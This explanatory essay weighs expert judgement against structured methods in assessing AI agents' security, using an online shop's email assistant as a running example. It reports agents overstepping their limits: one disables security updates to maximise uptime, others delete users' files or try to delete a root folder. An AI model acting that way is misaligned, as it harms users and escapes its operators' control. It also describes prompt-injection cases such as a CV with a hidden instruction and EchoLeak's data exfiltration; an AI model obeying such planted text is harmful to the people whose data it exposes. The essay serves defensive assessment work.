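# Expert judgement and structured methods in the security risk assessment of AI agents

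## What a security risk assessment of an AI agent involves

A security risk assessment is a judgement about what could go wrong with a computer system, how likely that is and how much it would matter. Organisations use these assessments to decide whether to deploy a system and which safeguards to add. AI agents are a fairly new kind of system to assess. In an agent, a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a shell, email or a database.

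Even a simple AI agent gives a security assessor a fair amount to consider. For example, a small online shop might set up an assistant to answer customer email. The assistant reads each message, looks up orders in the customer database and sends a reply without an employee checking it first. It cannot change the database or spend money.

### The vocabulary of risk

The basic terms come from general information security. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which the US standards institute NIST wrote for federal agencies, defines them. An asset is anything the organisation values, such as the shop's customer records and its reputation. A threat is an event or circumstance that could do harm through the system, such as a stranger emailing the assistant to get other customers' addresses. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit. For example, the assistant's database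 account can read every customer's record, although it needs only the record of the person writing in. Likelihood is how probable it seems that the threat will occur and do harm, impact is the size of the harm, and a control is a safeguard that reduces either.

A risk rating combines likelihood and impact. NIST splits likelihood into the chance that someone will attempt an attack and the chance that an attempt would do harm. Suppose an assessor rates the chance of an attempt as high, the chance of harm as moderate, and the impact as high because a leak could expose the whole customer list. In NIST's sample tables, the first two ratings combine into a moderate overall likelihood, which with a high impact gives a moderate risk. If a colleague rates the chance of harm as high but agrees on the other ratings, the risk is high.

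If the shop then adds a control that limits the database account to the records of the customer who wrote in, impact falls to low and both assessors arrive at a low risk, although they still disagree about the chance of harm. The result also depends on the rule for combining the two likelihoods. NIST lets organisations choose their own, and if the shop used the larger of the two, the first assessor would also have reached a high risk before the control was added.

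### Why agents are harder to assess than ordinary software

The stranger's email could work through prompt injection, an attack in which text the model reads acts as an instruction to it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can almost completely prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the user's text to the database separately. But a language model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

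David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this. In the position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), security researchers from Google, other companies and several universities go a little further, conjecturing that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to tell instructions from data. The record so far fits that conjecture. In their survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025), Chhabra, Datta and colleagues cite work in which attackers who adapted to the defence they faced succeeded 50% of the time against eight different defences. They also describe EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit against Microsoft Copilot in which an email could make the assistant send out sensitive data without the user doing anything, which is nearly the same as the shop's case. An assessor therefore has to assume the weakness will remain and ask how much damage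 it could do.

Agents also behave differently from one run to the next. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that assurance for agents can therefore only be statistical, whereas flaws in ordinary software can often be definitively fixed. For example, if a malicious email works on average once in fifty attempts, an assessor who tries it ten times will miss the problem about 82% of the time, but an attacker who sends it a hundred times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

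An agent can also cause harm without an attacker, and an assessor who considers only attacks will miss this. Guidance on agentic AI from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require a restart. Chhabra and colleagues point out that a badly worded request can have a similar effect. Infosecurity Magazine reports that security staff worry about over-permissive agents deleting users' files, and cites the personal agent OpenClaw as an example. NIST's definition of a threat already includes such cases, since it covers human error and equipment failure as well as attacks.

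The agent's tools probably make the biggest difference. The Australian Signals Directorate says that an agent's privileges directly determine the level of risk it can introduce. David C suggests assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, then asking what the worst outcome would be. For the shop, that means imagining a stranger with a login to the customer database. He also repeats a rule from an online discussion that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. The shop's control corrects its original design, which breaks this rule.

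Adding a refund tool to the same model would require a new assessment, even if its instructions stayed the same. But the list of tools does not determine how the agent will use them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can request permissions to match, whereas an agent's job depends on what the user asks for.

### Threat modelling and its tools

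Threat modelling is the part of a risk assessment that starts from a system's design. Shostack's *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) organises it around four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, how the team will respond, and whether it did a good job. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, softens the last question to "a good enough job". Shostack accepts that this wording helps beginners but thinks it distracts from whether the work improves over the years.

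A common way to answer the question of what we are working on is to draw a data flow diagram. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012) lists its elements as processes, data stores, the flows of data between them, and the outside parties that deal with the system. The shop's diagram would show the customer, the assistant and the database, with arrows for the email, the query, the result and the reply.

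A trust boundary is a line on that diagram where data or commands pass between parts that the organisation trusts to different degrees. The obvious one runs between the customer and the assistant. The assessor should also draw one between the assistant and the database, because the email's text passes straight into the model that writes the queries. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly recommends treating the model as untrusted and checking each of its requests from outside the model.

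STRIDE is a checklist of six threat types used to identify what can go wrong. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) proposed it for Microsoft's product teams. In a later version, the assessor applies the list to each element of the diagram in turn. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes this version as usable by non-experts.

| Threat type | Meaning | In the shop's assistant |
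|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone or something else | A stranger writes in a real customer's name |
| Tampering | Changing something without authority | Someone alters the order records the assistant relies on |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record can settle it | The shop cannot show which email led to a reply |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to someone with no right to it | A reply contains another customer's address |
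| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | A flood of long emails uses up the assistant's budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | An email steers queries that only staff should run |

The types overlap, as Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* notes. In the shop, the disclosure happens through elevation of privilege, so two careful assessors could file the same attack under different types. This matters when someone later counts the threats each assessor found.

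An attack tree works backwards from a harm, with the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it branching off below. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) introduced the idea to a general readership of programmers. If the goal is to get another customer's address, one branch is to pose as that customer. Another is to plant an instruction in an email, which succeeds only if the model follows the instruction, the database returns the record and the reply reaches the attacker. Blocking any one of these steps stops that attack. The book chapter *Attack Trees* (2014) suggests using trees either to find threats or to organise threats found by another method.

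All of these tools predate language-model agents, and researchers have since proposed frameworks made for agents.

### Two ways of working

An experienced security engineer might look at the shop's plan for ten minutes, recall a similar case and flag the database account. This is experience-based judgement, which follows no prescribed procedure. Someone else might draw the diagram, check each element against the six STRIDE threat types and rate every threat using a table. This is a structured method, a written procedure that fixes what to examine, in what order, and how to rate the findings.

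Expert judgement and structured methods have coexisted for a long time. Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE* describes a paper on smart-card security that Shostack and Schneier wrote at about the time STRIDE appeared, and sums up that paper's stance as "we experts have thought hard about these problems". Kohnfelder and Garg's STRIDE, by contrast, gave product teams a list to work through themselves.

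Whether expert judgement or a structured method is better depends on what one wants from an assessment, and at least four qualities matter. Completeness is whether the assessment finds the threats that exist. Accuracy is whether the threats it reports are real and the ratings right. Repeatability is whether another assessor, or the same one next year, would reach the same result. NIST uses "repeatability" only for the comparison over time and calls agreement between experts "reproducibility", but people commonly use "repeatability" for both. Cost is mostly skilled people's time, which matters much more when an organisation has two hundred agents to assess instead of one.

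Expert judgement and structured methods may well differ on each of these, and not always in the same direction. A checklist might keep an assessor from forgetting known risks but still miss any its author never thought of. NIST warns that the starting point can bias the result, because beginning from threats, assets or vulnerabilities can each leave some risks unidentified. It suggests adding a second starting point. A quick verdict takes little effort from someone who is already an expert, but it may be hard for anyone else to reproduce or check. Evidence is needed to show how far each of these suspicions is true.

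Most assessments mix expert judgement with structured methods. The tables in NIST's guide fix how to combine a likelihood with an impact, but a person still has to decide that the likelihood is moderate. NIST cautions that experts relying on their own experience can produce significantly different results unless each level is clearly defined or has good examples. Structure can also help experienced people. Microsoft used to ask staff with some exposure to security to brainstorm threats from a diagram, and found that this worked "a lot better with some structure", though that is a trainer's impression, not a measurement. The Threat Modeling Manifesto recommends both a systematic approach and informed creativity, and rejects the idea that threat modeling depends on a gifted individual. Assessors therefore usually have to choose which steps to fix in writing and which to leave to judgement.

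### Measuring an assessment

Precision measures an assessment's accuracy, and recall measures its completeness. Suppose the shop's assistant faces ten real threats, and an assessor reports eight threats, of which six are real. Precision is the share of reported threats that are real, 6 out of 8, or 75%. Recall is the share of real threats that the assessor reported, 6 out of 10, or 60%. Calculating recall requires a full list of the real threats. In a study, that list generally comes from other experts, so a threat that everyone overlooked doesn't lower any assessor's score.

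For repeatability, the simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of items to which two assessors give the same rating. If they rate ten threats as high or low and match on eight, exact agreement is 80%. Some of those matches would happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two assessors each rate five threats high and five low, they would agree half the time by chance (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5). With an observed agreement of 0.8, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

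Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the ratings are the same. Suppose two assessors each rate ten threats, calling nine low and one high, but choose different threats as the high one. They agree on eight of the ten. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is slightly below zero. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that allows any number of assessors and missing ratings, drops in the same way. Gwet's AC2 estimates chance agreement differently, at 0.18 in this case, and stays high.

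| Ratings by each assessor | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five high, five low | 80% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| One high, nine low | 80% | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.76 |

All of these figures are correct. They differ because the assessors in the bottom row agree that most threats are minor but disagree completely about which one is serious, and the measures weigh those two facts differently. An agreement score therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used and roughly how the ratings were spread. On scales with more than two levels, alpha and AC2 can also count a disagreement between "high" and "very high" as smaller than one between "high" and "low". No agreement measure shows whether the ratings are correct, because two assessors can make the same mistake.

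Calibration is the match between the probabilities a person states and how often the events happen. If an assessor gives each of ten events a 20% chance and two of them occur, the assessor is well calibrated on that small sample. If six occur, the estimates were far too low. Checking calibration requires stated probabilities and known outcomes, and security ratings often come with neither. On NIST's scale for accidents, "moderate" can mean one to ten times a year, which the shop could check against its own records. On NIST's scale for attacks, "moderate" means only that an adversary is "somewhat likely" to try, and NIST explains that its likelihoods are scores, not probabilities in the strict sense. It is hard to see how many later attacks, or how few, would show such a rating to be wrong.

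## What research on expertise says about trusting experience

Psychologists have studied expert judgement for decades. Gary Klein and like-minded researchers interviewed people such as fire commanders about their work and were impressed by their judgement, while Daniel Kahneman grew sceptical after running experiments in which intuitive judgement often went wrong. Kahneman and Klein spent several years looking for the source of their disagreement, and their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) reports that they agreed on most points. None of the studies described here tested anyone on computer security, but they show what conditions experience needs in order to produce good judgement, and one can ask whether agent security provides those conditions.

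### How experts recognise a situation

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents. The researchers identified 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else. They found signs that the officer had compared options at fewer than 12% of these points, although they had expected to hear about hard choices. At 127 of the 156 points, the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and knew what to do. The officers often didn't feel that they had made a decision.

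The recognition-primed decision model describes how this works:

1. The officer takes in the scene: the goal, what he can see, hear and feel, and what is probably causing it.
2. The scene matches a familiar type, which he has built up from many earlier incidents.
3. The type brings expectations about what should happen next, and a short queue of actions with the most typical first.
4. If there is any doubt about the first action, he imagines carrying it out.
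5. He then goes ahead, adapts the action to fix a flaw, or drops it and tries the next one.

One commander arrived at a highway overpass to find a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a road sign, with two of his crew holding her arms and legs. He first considered the usual rescue harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and the crew. A rescue strap had the same problem, and other ways of using the strap were too complicated to talk the crew through. Less than a minute after he began, he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which is easy to attach from behind.

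The belt was too big. The woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a second crew on a ladder below. Afterwards the commander realised he could have tied a rope to her wrists. He had not thought of it because ropes were no longer a standard rescue tool.

The engineer who glances at the online shop's plan, recalls a similar case and flags the database account is probably doing much the same thing as the commander. But the commander can stop looking once he has one action that works, whereas a security assessor needs to find all the serious threats and can't tell from recognising one how many are left.

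Experts can also recognise that something is wrong. In another incident, an officer's crew sprayed water on what looked like the centre of a house fire, with little effect. The house was very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect did not fit the usual pattern of a house fire.

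These accounts come from the officers' own memories, and the researchers say they were interested in how the officers decided, not whether they were correct. So the study is good evidence that experienced people decide by recognition, but it can't show how often they are right.

### Why simple formulas often predict better

The sceptical research goes back to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. He reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts from simple statistical formulas. The outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every case. Meehl attributed this partly to clinicians ignoring base rates (how common an outcome is in general).

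Meehl compared ways of combining information. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the clinical method as informal reflection, sometimes with discussion, and the mechanical method as a fixed procedure such as an equation. A clinician could still supply many of the facts that go into the equation.

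The later evidence is larger and somewhat less one-sided. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the formula was better in 63 studies, there was no real difference in 65, and the clinicians were better in 8. The clinicians did at least as well as the formula in slightly more than half of the studies, but a formula that only ties with an expert is usually much cheaper to use.

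The formulas need not be sophisticated. The usual kind is a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each x is a fact about the case, such as a test score, and each weight w sets how much that fact counts. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past outcomes. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), showed that giving every fact the same weight works well, provided the facts are on a common scale and each is scored so that a higher value predicts a higher outcome.

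Suppose applicants to a graduate school have an average test score of 700 and an average grade of 3.5, with standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) of 50 and 0.2. An applicant with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 is one standard deviation above average on the test and one below on grades, for a total of 0. An applicant with 680 and 3.7 is 0.4 standard deviations below average on the test and one above on grades, for a total of 0.6, and so ranks higher.

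Dawes compared several ways of making such predictions. The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| What they predicted | Human judges | Formula imitating each judge | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
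| The same students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look, although the pattern is the same in every row. The judges of students' grades were graduate students, and the 0.19 for an admissions committee is based on only 23 people.

The imitation column helps explain this. To build the imitation, a statistician works out how much weight a judge seems to give each piece of information, then applies those weights to the cases in place of the judge. The imitation uses no information that the judge lacks, yet it outperformed 26 of 29 clinical psychologists. It does better because it always produces the same answer from the same facts, while people often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice.

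Dawes also tried random weights, fixing only whether each fact should raise or lower the prediction. On average these did about as well as the imitations. The judges' main contribution seems to have been knowing which facts mattered and in which direction. In a study by Einhorn that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did.

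A formula does worse than a person who knows something decisive that it leaves out. The encyclopedia entry *Paul Meehl* gives Meehl's standard example, in which a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema, but the clinician knows the person has just broken a leg, so the clinician should overrule the formula. Meehl thought mental health professionals rarely have information this clear. A security assessor might have it more often, for example after learning that the password to the shop's database leaked last week.

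Formulas also lose much of their advantage where the cues are strong, because people with enough practice and feedback find those cues themselves. Very predictable tasks are an exception, because people occasionally stop paying attention to them. Kahneman and Klein give the example of automatic trains at airports. Checking whether any of two hundred agents can write to a database is probably such a task, and a script should do it.

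### When experience deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein accept the economist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Intuition can therefore be reliable only if there are regular patterns to recognise and the expert has had a chance to learn them.

Their first condition is an environment with valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. They could not at first explain how, but researchers later identified the cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature. A trader has little chance of predicting a share's price from public information, because the price already reflects that information. The environment can still be uncertain, as in poker, where players never know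 the next card but improve their odds by playing well.

The second condition is enough practice, with quick and clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable, so this condition depends on the first. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which infected them and made his predictions come true.

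An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and was confident he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as confident about the next candidate.

Shanteau argued in *Competence in experts* (1992) that researchers disagreed about how well experts perform largely because they had studied different jobs. As Kahneman and Klein report his findings, the experts who did well included livestock judges, grain inspectors, test pilots, chess masters and accountants. Those who did badly included stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The jobs in which experts did well tended to have predictable outcomes, good feedback and material that stayed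 the same while the expert examined it.

I would not rely heavily on any single entry, because researchers used different standards. Those in Klein's tradition usually count someone as an expert if colleagues do, whereas those in Kahneman's often ask whether the person can beat the best available formula, a harder standard to meet.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. For example, an auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions. Whether a security assessor is an expert is therefore too broad a question.

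### Agent security against these conditions

Some cues carry over from older software, such as an account with more access than its job requires, or text from strangers reaching a component that can act on it. An engineer who has seen both problems in web applications will probably notice them in the shop's assistant within minutes, and will be right to worry about them.

Familiarity can also mislead. An engineer who sees prompt injection as a form of SQL injection might expect a similarly dependable fix, which is the mistake David C's post warned about. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters who faced a fire in a skyscraper whose heat shielding was unexpectedly damaged. Their years of fighting other fires had not taught them what to expect.

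Feedback is a bigger problem. If the shop's assistant runs for a year without a known incident, it may be secure, or nobody may have attacked it, or someone may have stolen addresses without leaving a trace. Suppose an assessor wrongly approves ten insecure agents, and each has an independent 5% chance of being successfully attacked that year. There is about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that none of them will be, in which case the assessor would see a perfect record and might well conclude that her judgement was sound.

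She also learns very little about how good her warnings are, even as she gains experience. If she tells the shop to restrict the database account and no attack follows, she cannot know whether the restriction prevented an attack or nobody would have tried one.

Agents also change too quickly for anyone to gain the kind of experience the fire officers had. A supplier can replace the language model behind the assistant while its tools and instructions stay the same, and a trick that failed last month might work on the new model. An assessor could, however, have 23 years of practice with access controls, which change more slowly. Her judgement about what the database account can reach therefore deserves more trust than her judgement about what the model will do with an unusual email.

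An experienced assessor may at least notice that a case is unfamiliar. Klein regards this as part of real expertise, as when physicians realise that a patient fits no known category and start searching deliberately for the diagnosis. But people without the relevant skill generally don't know that they lack it.

### Finding an attack and estimating its likelihood

A security assessment usually combines two tasks that differ in how well they meet these conditions. The first is finding an attack that works. A tester can send a malicious email to a copy of the shop's assistant and see within seconds whether it replies with another customer's address. She can change the wording and try again hundreds of times in a week. This is close to the practice that Kahneman and Klein describe, so real skill can develop. The feedback is less clear when an attack fails, because the agent may behave differently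 on the next run.

Estimating how likely someone is to attack the shop this year is different, because it depends on who the attackers are, what they want and which easier targets they have, and the assessor can observe almost none of this. The assessor finds out whether the estimate was right months later, if at all. Shanteau lists intelligence analysts, who also have to predict the behaviour of hidden opponents, among the experts who did badly.

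The same person often both tests agents and predicts whether criminals will attack them, which makes overconfidence likely. Kahneman and Klein describe professionals who get good feedback on short-term questions, which makes them confident about long-term ones, where feedback is sparse. A tester who has broken into thirty agents has good reason to believe that she can break into the next one, but much less reason to trust her feeling that criminals will do so by the end of the year.

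Listing threats from a design, as in threat modelling, falls somewhere between the two. The assessor gets quick feedback on a suspected threat if someone builds the system and tries the attack, but gets none if the list is filed away untested. An organisation that wants its assessors to improve should therefore send them the results of later tests. The accuracy of security experts is a separate question that requires studies of those experts.

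### Is the case for formulas a case for checklists?

Researchers could fit and test the formulas that beat clinicians because they knew which patients were psychotic and what grades the students got. Nobody has a comparable record of thousands of agents, with each one's features and whether attackers later broke into it. This lack of outcome data is the usual reason given for doubting that a security checklist would likewise beat a security engineer.

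Kahneman and Klein list the requirements for building a formula, and agent security falls short on most of them. The people building it should be confident in their list of variables and have a reliable way to measure the outcome and a body of similar cases. Conditions should be unlikely to change so much that the formula becomes obsolete. The benefits should also justify the cost, which is the one requirement that an organisation with hundreds of agents might easily meet.

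I think a second reason for caution is that the formulas in these studies combined facts that someone had already chosen, while a checklist such as STRIDE mainly prompts an assessor to look for threats. Dawes found that people are good at choosing what to look at. A checklist may still help them choose, especially if they are beginners, but Meehl's result doesn't show that it does.

Dawes would not fully accept the reply about outcome data. He recommends simple formulas even when nobody can measure the outcome, as long as people know roughly which factors matter and in which direction. His examples include a dispute over which bullet the Denver police should use. Researchers asked policymakers what they cared about, had ballistics experts rate each bullet on those criteria, and weighted the criteria equally. The chosen bullet was better at stopping an attacker and less likely to injure people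 than the one in use, and all sides accepted it.

That is a good argument for separating factual ratings from the decision about how much each factor should count. It is weaker evidence for the formula itself. Dawes acknowledges that all but eight of the bullets were clearly worse than some other bullet, and any set of weights would have picked one of those eight.

Adding up ratings can also give misleading results in security assessments. Suppose an attack needs three steps to succeed, and an assessor rates each from 0 (blocked) to 10 (wide open). An agent rated 10, 10 and 0 has a higher total (20) than one rated 5, 5 and 5 (15), although the attack cannot succeed against the first agent and might well succeed against the second. Simple sums work best when an increase in any factor raises the risk regardless of the other factors, which isn't the case when an attack needs every step to succeed.

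The lessons for agent security are therefore fairly modest. A fixed rule for combining ratings should make assessments more consistent, and inconsistency was a large part of the problem with the clinicians' predictions. But without outcomes to check it against, the rule could give the same wrong answer every time.

Kahneman and Klein also agreed on the value of methods that add a little structure to experience. Their example is the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and each member spends two minutes writing down why. The shop's staff could imagine that the assistant has leaked the whole customer list. The method is based on research suggesting that people think of more criticisms when they are told that a failure is certain. It also lets people voice doubts before the organisation commits to the plan. It does not estimate how likely each imagined failure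 is.

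## How experienced assessors work, from interviews and published rules of thumb

Several research teams have asked security specialists how they assess systems, and one team watched them do it. These specialists worked on medical devices, vehicles, industrial equipment and ordinary business software. The sources on AI agents are interviews with developers and rules of thumb published by experienced people.

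### Twelve experts and a surgical robot

For *There are rabbit holes I want to go down that I’m not*, Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people who work on medical device security. Regulators require threat modelling for these devices but do not prescribe a method, so the participants knew the task and could choose how to do it. Nine of them had at least ten years' experience.

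Each participant received diagrams of two of three invented devices: an insulin pump that sets its own doses, a surgical robot that a surgeon operates remotely, and a DNA sequencer. They had about half an hour for each and thought aloud as they named threats and fixes. If someone got stuck, the interviewer asked about a likely weak spot, such as how the device would get updates.

The experts addressed roughly the same issues as Shostack's four questions, but in no fixed order. Some began with a threat, some with a possible injury to the patient, and some with a fix. One began with hardware that would keep the insulin pump within safe limits.

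This habit makes their work hard to score. Only five of the 12 mentioned elevation of privilege, but all 12 proposed the usual defence against it, controls on who may do what. The researchers counted only threats that a participant named aloud. Ranking assessors by the number of threats they list could therefore underrate people who think of the fix first.

Experts relied heavily on memory, even when assessing unfamiliar devices. One expert who knew nothing about surgical robots noticed that the robot's cart might be listening for network connections. This suggested that the cart had open ports (points where a computer accepts connections), which might provide a way to reach the operating system. The expert knew that manufacturers tend to leave ports open to send out patches. Like the fire commanders in Klein's study, this expert recognised a familiar pattern, but had learned it on other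 kinds of equipment.

The researchers also recorded how each expert moved around the diagram, over 24 reviews in all.

| How the expert moved through the system | Reviews |
|---|---|
| A mixture of approaches, or no clear pattern | 11 |
| One use case at a time | 6 |
| One component at a time, in order | 6 |
| One pair of connected components at a time | 1 |

Half of the experts changed approach between their first device and their second. One complained that formal threat modelling stopped them from following up interesting leads.

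A use case is a task that someone carries out with the system. For the robot, one expert traced an operation from the surgeon's controls to the instruments inside the patient, and then the video back to the surgeon. Another traced a software update for the sequencer, adding a manual step before installation and a recalibration afterwards to make sure the results were still correct. Tracing a whole task can reveal problems that no single component would show, but an assessor who forgets a task will miss the problems specific to it. In the online shop, tracing a complaint from the inbox to the reply would cross both trust boundaries but would not show who can edit the assistant's instructions.

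The experts set their priorities mainly by danger to patients. In 11 of the 24 reviews, safety came first and guided the rest of the analysis. One expert gave low priority to servers that only analysed data in the background, because an attack on them could expose records but not hurt the patient during surgery.

The assessments still had gaps. The US regulator asks manufacturers to consider attacks that could harm many patients at once, but only two participants did so. One of them noted that an attacker who broke into the pump manufacturer's cloud storage could affect every user. The researchers did not see anyone review a finished assessment for gaps. By that stage, participants were deciding which fixes mattered most and which risks the hospital or the patient would have to manage.

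Interviews like these are good evidence of how people order their work, and the participants said they work in much the same way on real devices. But we can't tell from the interviews whether the assessments were right. Expert reviewers had expected all the threats that participants named, but the researchers did not measure how many each person missed. (A trial of a different method at New York City Cyber Command did look for security improvements.) The interviewer's prompts may also have made the reviews more complete than these experts would have managed alone.

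Thompson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that threat modelling needs to flow freely, partly because experienced people chose to work that way. That choice is weak evidence, since Kahneman also felt confident in his assessments of officer candidates, and they were almost worthless. Thompson and colleagues also cite stronger evidence from psychological research on creativity, which recommends free thinking alongside some systematic structure.

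### Mixed methods and trust in the expert

For *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice* (2021), Jamil, ben Othmane and Valani interviewed 11 security experts about systems in which computers control physical equipment, such as vehicles and factories. The researchers had hoped to collect threat models of a real open-source system, but the volunteers did not want to spend the time, so the study relies entirely on what the interviewees said about their work.

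Six of the 11 experts used STRIDE, although Microsoft designed it for software. Most combined several methods and industry standards, and some said each gave them a different view of the system's weaknesses. Combining methods took longer because they had to go over the same system two or more times. One expert drew a data flow diagram, noted where the physical parts were and used STRIDE to produce a first list of threats. Some experts then added to such a list from their own experience.

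The assessors looked for different things depending on their background. Those trained on control systems asked how an attacker could take over the machinery, while those from IT asked mostly about data. Several had worked in more than one industry, such as mining and transport, and found that their knowledge of threats did not transfer well.

The same thing could easily happen when these experts assess agents. Six of the 11 discussed the integrity of data and six discussed its availability, but only one discussed confidentiality. That makes sense for a car, where a false or missing command can kill someone. An assessor who applied the same priorities to the shop's assistant might pay too little attention to the theft of customers' addresses.

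Most of the experts said the quality of a threat model depends on the skill of the person who made it and the thoroughness of the work. One said it depends on "the expert, nothing else". A few judged quality through peer review, checks at project milestones or a list of requirements. Managers sometimes ask more than one expert for a threat model of the same system, especially after an attack. Comparing those threat models would be a good test of how far the experts agree, but Jamil and colleagues had only the interviews.

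Eight of the 11 participants had some process for updating a threat model when the system changed, though some followed it only to get the system to its next release stage. This may be tolerable for a car that receives two software updates a year, but it is a bigger problem for an agent whose supplier can replace the language model at any time.

Ordinary software teams seem to work less formally. In *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features*, Hermann, Peldszus and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners at 15 companies about how they choose protections such as encryption and access control. Half were developers and only five were security engineers. Seventeen said threat modelling took place and eight said it did not. The modelling was usually lightweight, without the element-by-element analysis of a method like STRIDE. Only five described more formal versions,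 and they worked in regulated fields such as cars and medicine.

Sixteen participants said they chose protections from experience, and nobody said the opposite. Experience could mean years of working with customers or copying what another system had. Twenty participants relied on the safe defaults of popular software frameworks and cloud services. One manager admitted not knowing what went on inside them and said they followed best practice, "at least that's what I hope". Teams that depended heavily on a cloud provider often asked only whether the provider's protections were sufficient.

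That shortcut is reasonable for encryption, which the provider probably does better than its customers would. It would fail for the shop's assistant, because no supplier can yet promise that its model will ignore instructions in a customer's email.

### What developers of agents worry about

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers who build agents for users. Seven worked on customer support, as the shop's assistant does. The developers were not experienced security assessors, and security was only one of their products' risks.

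Before the interview, each developer filled in a questionnaire about which risks applied to the product. In the hour-long interview, they recalled how their team had discussed such risks, then ranked five they had marked as relevant. Finally, they drew a bow-tie diagram of one risk the team had tried to reduce. A bow-tie diagram shows the risk in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other, along with the controls meant to deal with each.

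The most common worry was inaccuracy, raised by 19 developers. Sixteen mentioned actions that nobody could explain or trace, 14 mentioned leaks of company secrets or personal information, and 10 mentioned attacks on or damage to the tools and data the agent could reach. The developers had already seen a list of risks in the questionnaire, so these figures don't measure what they would have noticed unprompted.

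Nine said they had to rely on their own judgement because their organisations had little guidance or expertise to offer. One said there were no senior people to ask because few people had built agents before. In at least one case, company cybersecurity staff outside the team noticed an agent trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a computer.

The developers ranked risks mainly by how they might affect the product's success. They asked whether a risk would make the agent worse at its job, put users off, cause a failure after launch or break the law. They ranked a risk higher if nobody quite knew how to fix it, and lower if they trusted the parts involved. For example, one developer was not very worried about the agent inventing tool calls, because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore". Fifteen developers also described risks that they saw as another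 team's responsibility.

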